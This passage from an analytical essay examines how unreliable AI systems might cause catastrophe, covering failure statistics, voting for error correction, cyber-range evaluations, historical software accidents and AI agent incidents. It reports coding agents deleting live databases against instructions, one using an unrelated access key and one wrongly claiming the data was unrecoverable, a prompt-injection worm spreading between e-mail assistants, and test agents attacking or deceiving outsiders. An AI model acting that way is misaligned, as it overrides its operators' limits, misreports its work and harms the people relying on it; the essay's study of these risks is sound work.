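Zhao looks for better evidence in repeated runs of the same task. Under his assumptions, METR's data never show the risk of failure falling as an agent works through a task. The older data suggest that this risk rises for the five strongest models. In the newer data, that result disappears when he uses only tasks on which METR timed real people. He also notes that several of his assumptions cannot be checked against the data, including that difficulty is distributed in the same way among tasks of every length. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they continue a task.

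### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The 62 per cent chance of success from a thousand attempts assumed that the attempts were independent. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,024 always works and the others never do, perhaps because the target has a defence that stops all but one of them. The average success rate is still 0.1 per cent, but repeating the same plan a thousand times doesn't improve an agent's chance of success. It would have to try about 640 different plans to reach 62 per cent.

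Real agents fall between these extremes. For example, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined METR's sets of repeated runs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Zhao reports that they found that every run had the same result in 83 per cent of the sets, compared with the about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

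Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's estimate of the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four runs succeed. This length would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon if the risk of failure were constant and the same for every task, and equal to the ordinary horizon if each task were either always or never solvable. Merlet Echavarría found that it is shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4.

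Correlated failures help defenders because they make repeated attempts less useful. Erratic behaviour therefore helps an attacker who can keep trying. Consider two models that each succeed in 10 per cent of their attacks. The erratic one has a 10 per cent chance on each attempt against any target, so within 22 attempts it has a 90 per cent chance of getting into a particular one. The consistent one always gets into one target in ten and never into the others, so its chance against a particular target stays at 10 per cent however many times it tries. Hägele and colleagues find that much of a model's error on long tasks comes from variation between runs, and a patient attacker can often overcome failures of that kind.

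### Correcting errors along the way

Restarting a four-week plan after a mistake is wasteful. Suppose the agent with the 16-hour horizon saves its work every 16 hours and can tell when a stage has gone wrong. It has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the ten stages, so it needs about 20 attempts at single stages, compared with about a thousand attempts at the whole plan. If each failed attempt carries a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the agent finishes the plan 39 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without saved work.

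An agent can also catch errors before they do damage. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, and a single error ruins it. The plan then succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time. If the agent instead works out each step three times independently and follows the majority, the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three tries are wrong. That happens 0.7 per cent of the time, so the whole plan succeeds 48 per cent of the time. With five tries at each step, it succeeds 89 per cent of the time.

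The mathematician John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) that a machine can compute reliably with unreliable parts if it carries each signal on many lines at once and repeatedly restores the majority value. If the parts' error rate is above a certain threshold, however, the correcting machinery adds more errors than it removes.

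*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading language models working alone could solve it with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

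Meyerson and colleagues made a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each time, the model received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all the moves without an error.

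Their formula shows why so few votes were enough. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has no realistic chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it a 35 per cent chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if the model erred on one move in ten, a lead of eight votes would give it at least a 90 per cent chance of completing a million moves.

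The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into tiny steps, and each call needed very little information. At every step, the right answer had to be at least as likely as any wrong one, or voting would have made the results worse. The errors also had to be fairly independent. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance, and one step in the full run took 18 rounds to settle. A plan to break into a company or seize power rarely comes with a correct strategy already divided into a million simple steps.

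Voting can therefore make an erratic system steady, but it can't correct a false belief that every copy of the system shares, just as averaging left bias unchanged in Hägele and colleagues' experiment. If every copy of the night assistant misreads the smudged label in the same way, they will all vote to send the tube to the school. Someone also has to set up the votes. That could be a person who wants to misuse the system, the developer of ordinary commercial software, or the agent itself when it is reasoning well.

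Some actions cannot be retried. An agent cannot recall an e-mail that has made its reader suspicious, or undo a failed login that set off an alarm. Most money transfers are hard to reverse, and nobody can take back a released pathogen or a missile strike. The agent can still vote on the wording of the e-mail before sending it, and it may be able to practise an attack on its own copy of the target's software. These precautions reduce errors of judgement, but they don't help with facts that the agent can learn only by acting, such as whether the reader already knows about the scheme. A plan with several irreversible steps that depend on such facts stays fragile however carefully the agent thinks about each one.

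### What current systems can complete

The calculations above use a horizon of 16 hours because METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure longer ones. METR added a warning about this in May 2026, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and GPT-4 has one of about four minutes. The estimates depend slightly on the choice of tasks, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set, the new figures generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

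Horizons at 80 per cent reliability are much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that METR added in April 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. AISI, which makes its own estimates for cybersecurity tasks and focuses on the 80 per cent level, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. It could not give precise figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because they succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks. Six of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every run. METR does not publish horizons at 99 per cent, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

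These figures measure the difficulty of tasks by the time a person would need, not how long an agent can work alone. METR bases that time on skilled people who are new to the job, and they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear results that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. A plan that has to deceive people or overcome resistance is messy, so an agent's horizon for it is probably shorter than on METR's tasks.

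Human hours are an uneven measure of task difficulty. For 29 per cent of METR's tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a measured time from people who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

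METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could do them separately. If a harmful project can be split up this way, its total length is a poor measure of its difficulty. A campaign that sends a different fraudulent message to each of a thousand people is a short task repeated many times, and one failure need not affect the rest.

AISI's simulated attacks are closer to a dangerous plan. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from the first survey of a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried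 no penalty.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. If the risk per hour were constant, the half-life on this one task would have grown from about 12 hours to about 27, although ten runs give only a rough estimate. The newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, whereas the earlier version had never finished it.

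By December 2026, the strongest models were no longer limited to partial success. AISI had built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

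The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for an administrator's account in the company's research division. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Without human help, the models completed the kind of long series of dependent choices that premise 1 describes.

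The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from assisting attacks. The network ran automated protection, but nobody was monitoring it, so a run could not end in discovery. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But AISI called the findings a conservative estimate, to be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Zero Energy shows that p in the formula above can be close to 1 on a task of this kind, but gives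 no information about d.

### One success or every success

Testing whether an agent is dangerous requires a different statistic from deciding whether to rely on it. An agent that completes a task in 30 per cent of independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding in all ten. A company that wants the agent to run its payroll every month needs it to succeed every time and rightly considers it useless, but a tester who wants to know whether it could break into the payroll system should look at the chance of at least one success.

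The tester should count only successes within the number of tries that a real attacker could pay for and would get before someone intervened, since even random typing would succeed eventually. Somebody also has to recognise the success. A successful break-in is obvious because the attacker gains access to the account. But if a model produces a thousand designs for a weapon and one of them would work, its user still has to find out which one, and the tests may be slow, expensive and conspicuous.

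The distinction matters for how AI developers justify releasing their models. Several have committed to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. A model that tests below that level therefore needs no further safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument. The developer claims that the system could not cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, whatever it tried to do.

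An inability argument is strong if the model lacks a necessary skill, like the night assistant that cannot work the robot, but much weaker if the model has the skill and uses it erratically. Few tests include enough attempts to tell these cases apart. If a model fails ten independent attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about half a million dollars.

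A dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up in testing can still occur many times after deployment. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, a developer who runs a thousand tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Over a million sessions of public use, it will happen about ten times.

AISI's results show how quickly a finding that a model can't do something can go out of date. One version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but the next version completed it. GPT-5.5 solved all but one of the long cybersecurity tasks every time, and it always solved that one too once AISI removed the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found that models kept making progress on its simulations up to the largest budget it tried, and it expected further gains beyond that. A developer who relies on a failed test should therefore report how many attempts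 the model had, how large its budget was, and whether it could save its work and vote on its steps. Partial progress is also worth reporting. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which was a better warning than a score of zero.

### How little a catastrophe might require

The length of a dangerous plan depends on the world as well as on the agent. If the easiest way to cause some disaster goes from taking 160 hours of skilled work to taking 16, the agent with the 16-hour horizon goes from a 0.1 per cent chance of success to a 50 per cent chance, without becoming any more rational.

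Nick Bostrom explored the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, but nobody knew this before physicists had done the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a person could have set off a nuclear explosion at home with glass, metal and a power source. Some people would have wanted to use such a device, and cities might not have survived. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing harmful acts and coordinating between governments. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. That far exceeds the threshold for a global catastrophe,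 though it need not be an existential one.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that such a technology exists, and nobody has found one as easy to use as his imaginary bomb, so premise 1 reasonably describes most routes to global catastrophe today. But it depends on current technology and defences, which both change. Premise 2 depends on them too, because whether an irrational system is too weak for a task depends on how difficult the task is.

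The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a severely irrational group can get with a hard task. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, examines the cult's weapons programmes, partly through interviews with imprisoned members. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war, and his followers set out to make biological and chemical weapons. Their beliefs were very poorly founded, but they had trained scientists, a lot of money, and several years to work.

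The biological programme failed completely. The cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and sprayed the product from vehicles, with no known victims. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and no one is known to have fallen ill. The bacteria belonged to a strain that vaccine makers use because it is harmless. This was a correlated failure, because every further attempt with that strain would have failed for the same reason.

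The chemical programme partly succeeded. The cult made the nerve agent sarin, but its plan to produce it on an industrial scale failed, and its members had accidents. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it released more on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and both the sarin and the method of releasing it were poor.

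Premise 3 held poorly in this case. Neighbours complained about the smell from the roof in 1993, but the authorities did not find the cause. After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The large raids on the cult came two days after the subway attack. So for about five years, the cult's failures carried a much lower risk of shutdown than the 10 per cent in the examples above.

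Premise 1 held up better. Despite all that money and effort, the cult killed hundreds of thousands of times fewer people than a global catastrophe would, because producing and spreading these weapons was harder than it had supposed. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette with many empty chambers and some loaded ones. Asahara's followers went from harmless anthrax to deadly sarin without becoming more rational.

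## Accidents that need no plan

The main objection to premise 1 is that a catastrophe takes a long series of well-chosen actions if the system starts with little authority, but one wrong action may be enough if it starts with a lot. Aum Shinrikyo had to make its weapons before it could use them, but the owners of a chemical plant have already given the system that runs it the power to do great harm.

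The arithmetic that protects people from an unreliable planner then works against them. Suppose an agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, and its errors are independent. If it attempts a plan of 10,000 actions that any error would ruin, it succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Now suppose that it has no plan and simply operates the valves in a plant where any error releases a toxic gas. Its chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a release is also about one in 22,000, so the chance of at least one release is

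1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent

To bring that down to 1 per cent, the plant's owners would need an agent that errs about once in a million actions.

Mistakes are less dangerous in most jobs than in this one. Most wrong actions do little harm, so the risk of catastrophe depends on the share of actions that are both wrong and disastrous. That share depends on the agent's authority as much as on its judgement. An agent that only drafts letters for a person to sign could be wrong half the time and almost never cause a disaster.

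### Complexity, speed and shared faults

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. One of his main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined and the operators misread what was happening. Perrow thought a system is prone to such accidents if it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack and no easy place to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can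 give the lecture next week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so an unexpected combination of faults can spread before anybody understands it.

Chin applies this theory to AI and gives the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One very large order to sell stock-market futures set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. The leading American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly losing almost $1 trillion in market value. No single program needed to malfunction. An automatic five-second pause in trading of the main futures contract broke the coupling, and the joint report by the two American market regulators found that prices began to recover after it.

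Other researchers have studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They credit training, backup equipment and a habit of reporting mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared their view with Perrow's, using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more close calls than these researchers would have expected. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. It is more useful as a list of conditions under which premise 3 is likely to fail, since people cannot stop a harm they do not understand or that has already spread.

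Identical copies of software can also fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail every day, and the company soon notices, repairs the damage and looks for the cause. If all the copies share one fault, the company may see nothing wrong for nearly three years before all 10,000 fail on the same morning. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases. Erratic agents tend to produce scattered failures, while agents that share a badly founded belief can produce simultaneous ones. Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for erratic systems than for consistently mistaken ones.

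### Two software failures

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code was part of a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A counter stopped the process when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not retest the old code.

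In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old code's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the switch started the old code, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

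The router's behaviour was nothing like a plan, and people had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed such messages as alerts. Senior staff then saw the positions growing. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. While the router kept trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too.

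That mistake is a good example of what Perrow described, because the operators responded sensibly to a fast process that they misunderstood. But the accident as a whole was easier to prevent than his theory suggests. The SEC found that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have averted it. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was less than half of California's $1 billion threshold. But the losses ran at about $10 million a minute, and another hour at that rate would have passed the threshold.

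A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did far more damage in July 2024. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly updates the software with descriptions of new attacks to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software was written to read 21 pieces of information about certain events, while another part supplied only 20. Neither the tests nor the earlier updates exposed the mismatch, because they all accepted any value in the 21st place. The update of 19 July was the first to look for a particular value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

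CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, according to the company's times, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2024). By then the faulty version had reached a vast number of machines. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledged that some kept crashing before they could download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate it. It took until 29 July for the number of machines online with the software to return to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

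Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The outage had wide effects because many of these machines belonged to businesses that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, $5.4 billion, or $43.6 million per affected company. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, this estimate covers only lost revenue and extra expenses and excludes Microsoft.

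*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found interruptions at 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify. The researchers detected the interruptions over the internet, so they could not tell whether any patients were harmed.

The estimated loss is more than five times California's threshold, but the outage would probably not count as a catastrophe under that law, because the law counts damaged or lost property but not lost revenue, and because a frontier model did not produce the update. The $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic require for a global catastrophe is about 1,850 times the estimated loss.

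### Systems that copy themselves

Knight and CrowdStrike installed the faulty software themselves, but a program that copies itself can spread without anyone installing it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one such program, now known as the Morris worm, on the early internet. According to the appeal court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he did not want the worm to slow computers down, so he had each new copy check whether the machine already held one. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by setting a machine to always report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway after one such report in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. Extra copies built up, about ten for every 70 further attempts, and many machines slowed to a halt.

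According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours. Programmers at several universities worked out how to block it, and most sites had removed it within two days. It did no permanent damage. During the first night, a friend of Morris's had sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Similarly, CrowdStrike's correction could not reach computers that the update had already crashed. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site, and the incident met none of the three bars for catastrophe.

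It is unclear how reassuring this is. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) warned that a slightly different program could have caused widespread damage. *The internet worm*, an analysis of the code in NASA's archive, cautions that the attack took place on an open research network and reveals little about closed networks that run critical operations. The worm was harmless partly because its author did not want to destroy anything, and partly because much less depended on the network then than now.

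In the comments under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger made the claim mentioned in the first section, that a powerful replicator could threaten humanity without being very rational. Shah asked whether he meant something like grey goo, an imaginary swarm of tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. Krueger said he did, in a sense. He wrote that if goo could use any matter on Earth and doubled every minute, it would almost certainly consume the planet in less than a day, setting aside problems of transport.

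If transport is ignored, one gram of goo would double often enough to exceed the mass of the Earth after 93 minutes. But once the goo had consumed what was next to it, only its outer edge would have anything left to consume, so its growth would depend on how fast that edge could move. To reach the far side of the world in a day from a single starting point, the edge would have to travel at more than 800 kilometres an hour.

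Krueger used the goo only to show that traits other than intelligence can let one thing outcompete another. He thought a fast-thinking AI system with serious flaws but great strategic skill was more realistic. Such a system would be much like the biased but purposeful ones in "Absurd goals and inconsistent preferences".

Shah replied that AI developers are trying to make systems more intelligent, not to make them replicate as fast as possible, so intelligence is the main thing to worry about. His main objection was that Krueger's worry is not actionable. He said that many things could in principle outcompete humanity, but that this won't change what he does unless somebody names a specific one that could plausibly exist. He called the worry similar in spirit to, though less absurd than, the idea that aliens buried a weapon that will explode tomorrow.

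Krueger answered that society does try to make systems as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks. He also feared that open-ended AI systems working in the real world might create replicators by accident and that people might not notice fast enough. He concluded that people should be more pessimistic about systems that seem benign.

Shah is right about grey goo, and a general warning that something unexpected might spread is a poor guide to how people should spend their time. His argument is weaker against software that replicates. Morris wanted his program to spread but took steps to restrain it, and it still multiplied much faster than he intended. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi have since built an example that uses AI, described in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). An e-mail contains text that makes an AI assistant copy the same text into its own outgoing messages, which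 then affect the assistants that read them. They tested it only on systems they had set up themselves. The text has no goals or beliefs, and it spreads because the assistants follow instructions that they should have treated as data.

A company worried about this can limit how many messages an assistant sends in an hour, or require a person to approve each message to a new address. These measures are modest, as is the danger they address. A software replicator could threaten humanity only if it had access to something much more dangerous than e-mail.

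### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. There is no public official report. The story comes mostly from a retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, and from Petrov, whom David Hoffman interviewed for the *Washington Post* in 1999.

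The satellites were built to detect the glow of rocket engines above American missile bases. That night the sun, the satellite and some high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight resembled launches. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov doubted it because ground radar had detected nothing, the system was new, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He said in later interviews that he had not been certain.

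The incident caused no harm and did not meet any threshold for catastrophe, but a nuclear war would probably have killed far more than 10 million people. The warning system had no goal of its own and did not need to outwit anybody. It assigned high confidence to one badly wrong claim, which is the second kind of irrationality described in the first section.

Petrov's decision is not the only reason that the false alarm passed safely. The warning system had no authority to launch anything. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe him and decide to respond, and they could have waited for radar to confirm it. The danger would have been much greater if the satellites had been connected directly to the missiles. The case is therefore strong evidence that a simple error can come close to the controls of a weapon, and weaker evidence that this one nearly caused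 a war. (Replacing Petrov with a language model would raise a separate question, and "Irrational parties in bargaining and military crises" describes how such models behave in simulated nuclear crises.)

### Coding agents that destroyed live data

None of these four failures involved a modern AI agent. The closest equivalents so far are cases where coding agents deleted data that a business was using. The harm has been small, but unlike Knight's router, the agents chose their own actions.

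In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but according to his posts on X, it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

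Alexey Grigorev, who runs the free course site DataTalks.Club, had a similar experience in early 2026. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to manage his servers through Terraform, a tool that keeps a file listing everything it controls. By his account, he had left this file on his old computer, so the agent began to create duplicates of servers that already existed. He asked it to remove the duplicates and gave it the old file. The agent loaded the file and ran the command that destroys everything listed in it, including the live database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups were also deleted. Amazon, which hosted the site, found another copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for letting it run such commands.

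In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that an AI agent had deleted his company's live database in nine seconds. The agent ran in the coding program Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it met a password problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to that environment. It used an access key that it had found in an unrelated file and that permitted almost any action. The hosting company kept its backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, but it later recovered the data.

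These accounts come from the owners, and people publicise dramatic failures much more often than routine use, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. They do show how little planning the harm required. Crane's agent had one false belief, about which environment the volume belonged to, and acted competently on it, much as the night assistant packed its mislabelled tube. The losses were far below any bar for catastrophe, but nothing in the agent's reasoning kept them small. The same assumption would have done much more harm if the volume had held a hospital's records.

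### How far the replies hold

People who want to ignore irrational systems can point out that somebody contained most of these accidents, which counts in favour of premise 3. But people may notice a harm before they are able to stop it. Knight's managers saw the problem when the market opened and took about 45 minutes to end it. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little over an hour, but by then this could only limit further damage. Containment also worked because people could repair most of what had broken, which would not be true of deaths in an explosion. CrowdStrike's software read from memory where it should not have but wrote nothing there, so people could restart the crashed machines.

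Another reply is that no accident of this kind has come close to causing extinction. If the claim is read narrowly, as being only about takeover, this reply is hardly necessary, because a router that loses money does not gain control of anything. The reply also has some force on the broader reading, because no one has described a plausible single mistake that would end humanity, and even a nuclear war started by a false alarm might leave many survivors.

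The record supports little more than that. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) warns against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. For example, suppose that software accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. Among accidents that cost at least $10 million, one in a million would then cost $10 trillion or more. A record of a few hundred accidents would almost certainly contain none that large, whether the pattern continued that far or stopped at $100 billion.

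Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters should then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The method can reduce fear, because a scenario that sounds alarming in outline may look very unlikely once somebody specifies every step. The method would also be a good test of the claim that an AI system could cause a global catastrophe by mistake. An underwriter would want to know exactly which action does the damage, who gave the system the power to take it, and why nothing stopped it.

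The best reply is that the fault in all these cases lay in the authority people had granted, so the remedy is ordinary safety engineering, which requires no theory of what an AI system wants. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight, one of its officials said that firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Replit separated its databases. CrowdStrike now releases such updates to a small group of machines first and expands the group only if nothing goes wrong. It has also added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of its list.

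Safety engineering can also make very unreliable systems fairly safe. If an independent check catches 99 per cent of the valve operator's dangerous errors, the chance of a gas release in 10,000 actions falls from near certainty to about 10 per cent. A second independent check of the same quality cuts it to about 0.1 per cent. But if the second check misses the same errors as the first, it adds nothing. This happened at CrowdStrike, where the automatic checker approved the update because it was also built on the assumption that the software would receive 21 pieces of information. CrowdStrike's product was a safety device, and Perrow had warned that such devices bring new ways to fail.

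Organisations also need to learn from small failures, and they often learn too little. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Fixing only the fault that occurred is more dangerous with AI agents, because they can fail in so many different ways. An engineer can list most of the ways a valve might fail, but few would have foreseen an agent finding a key in an unrelated file and using it to delete a volume. Limiting an agent's authority is harder when the agent can find keys that give it more. "Capable agents with poor judgement: the incidents of 2026" covers cases in which agents went much further beyond what their operators had allowed.

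The reply is nonetheless largely right about the remedy, but it does not show that very irrational systems can be ignored. If these systems are safe only because engineers restrict them and check their work, as in Marklund and colleagues' electricity-grid example, somebody has to pay attention to them. The reply does give researchers who study takeover a good reason to leave the problem to safety engineers and regulators, as long as those people are working on it.

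### Rules that follow the use

The European Union's AI Act partly reflects this view. Its duties for "high-risk" systems depend on what a system is for, not how capable it is. They cover listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity, as well as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. Even a weak program can be high-risk if it controls part of a power grid. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, by contrast, starts from the amount of computing used to train the model.

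Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Because the Act's high-risk duties depend on a list of uses, they would have missed most of the software in this section even if all of it had counted as AI. The list does not include share trading, which other rules cover, or maintaining an ordinary company's database. The Act's preamble does not count components used only for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure, so the duties would probably not have covered CrowdStrike's product. The Act also does not apply to systems used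 only for military purposes, such as a satellite network that watches for nuclear missiles.

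## Capable agents with poor judgement: the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked or tried to deceive organisations and people outside the test. The agents were skilled enough at hacking to break into professionally defended systems. Some of them also misjudged what environment they were in, what their task allowed, or how far it was worth going to get a good score.

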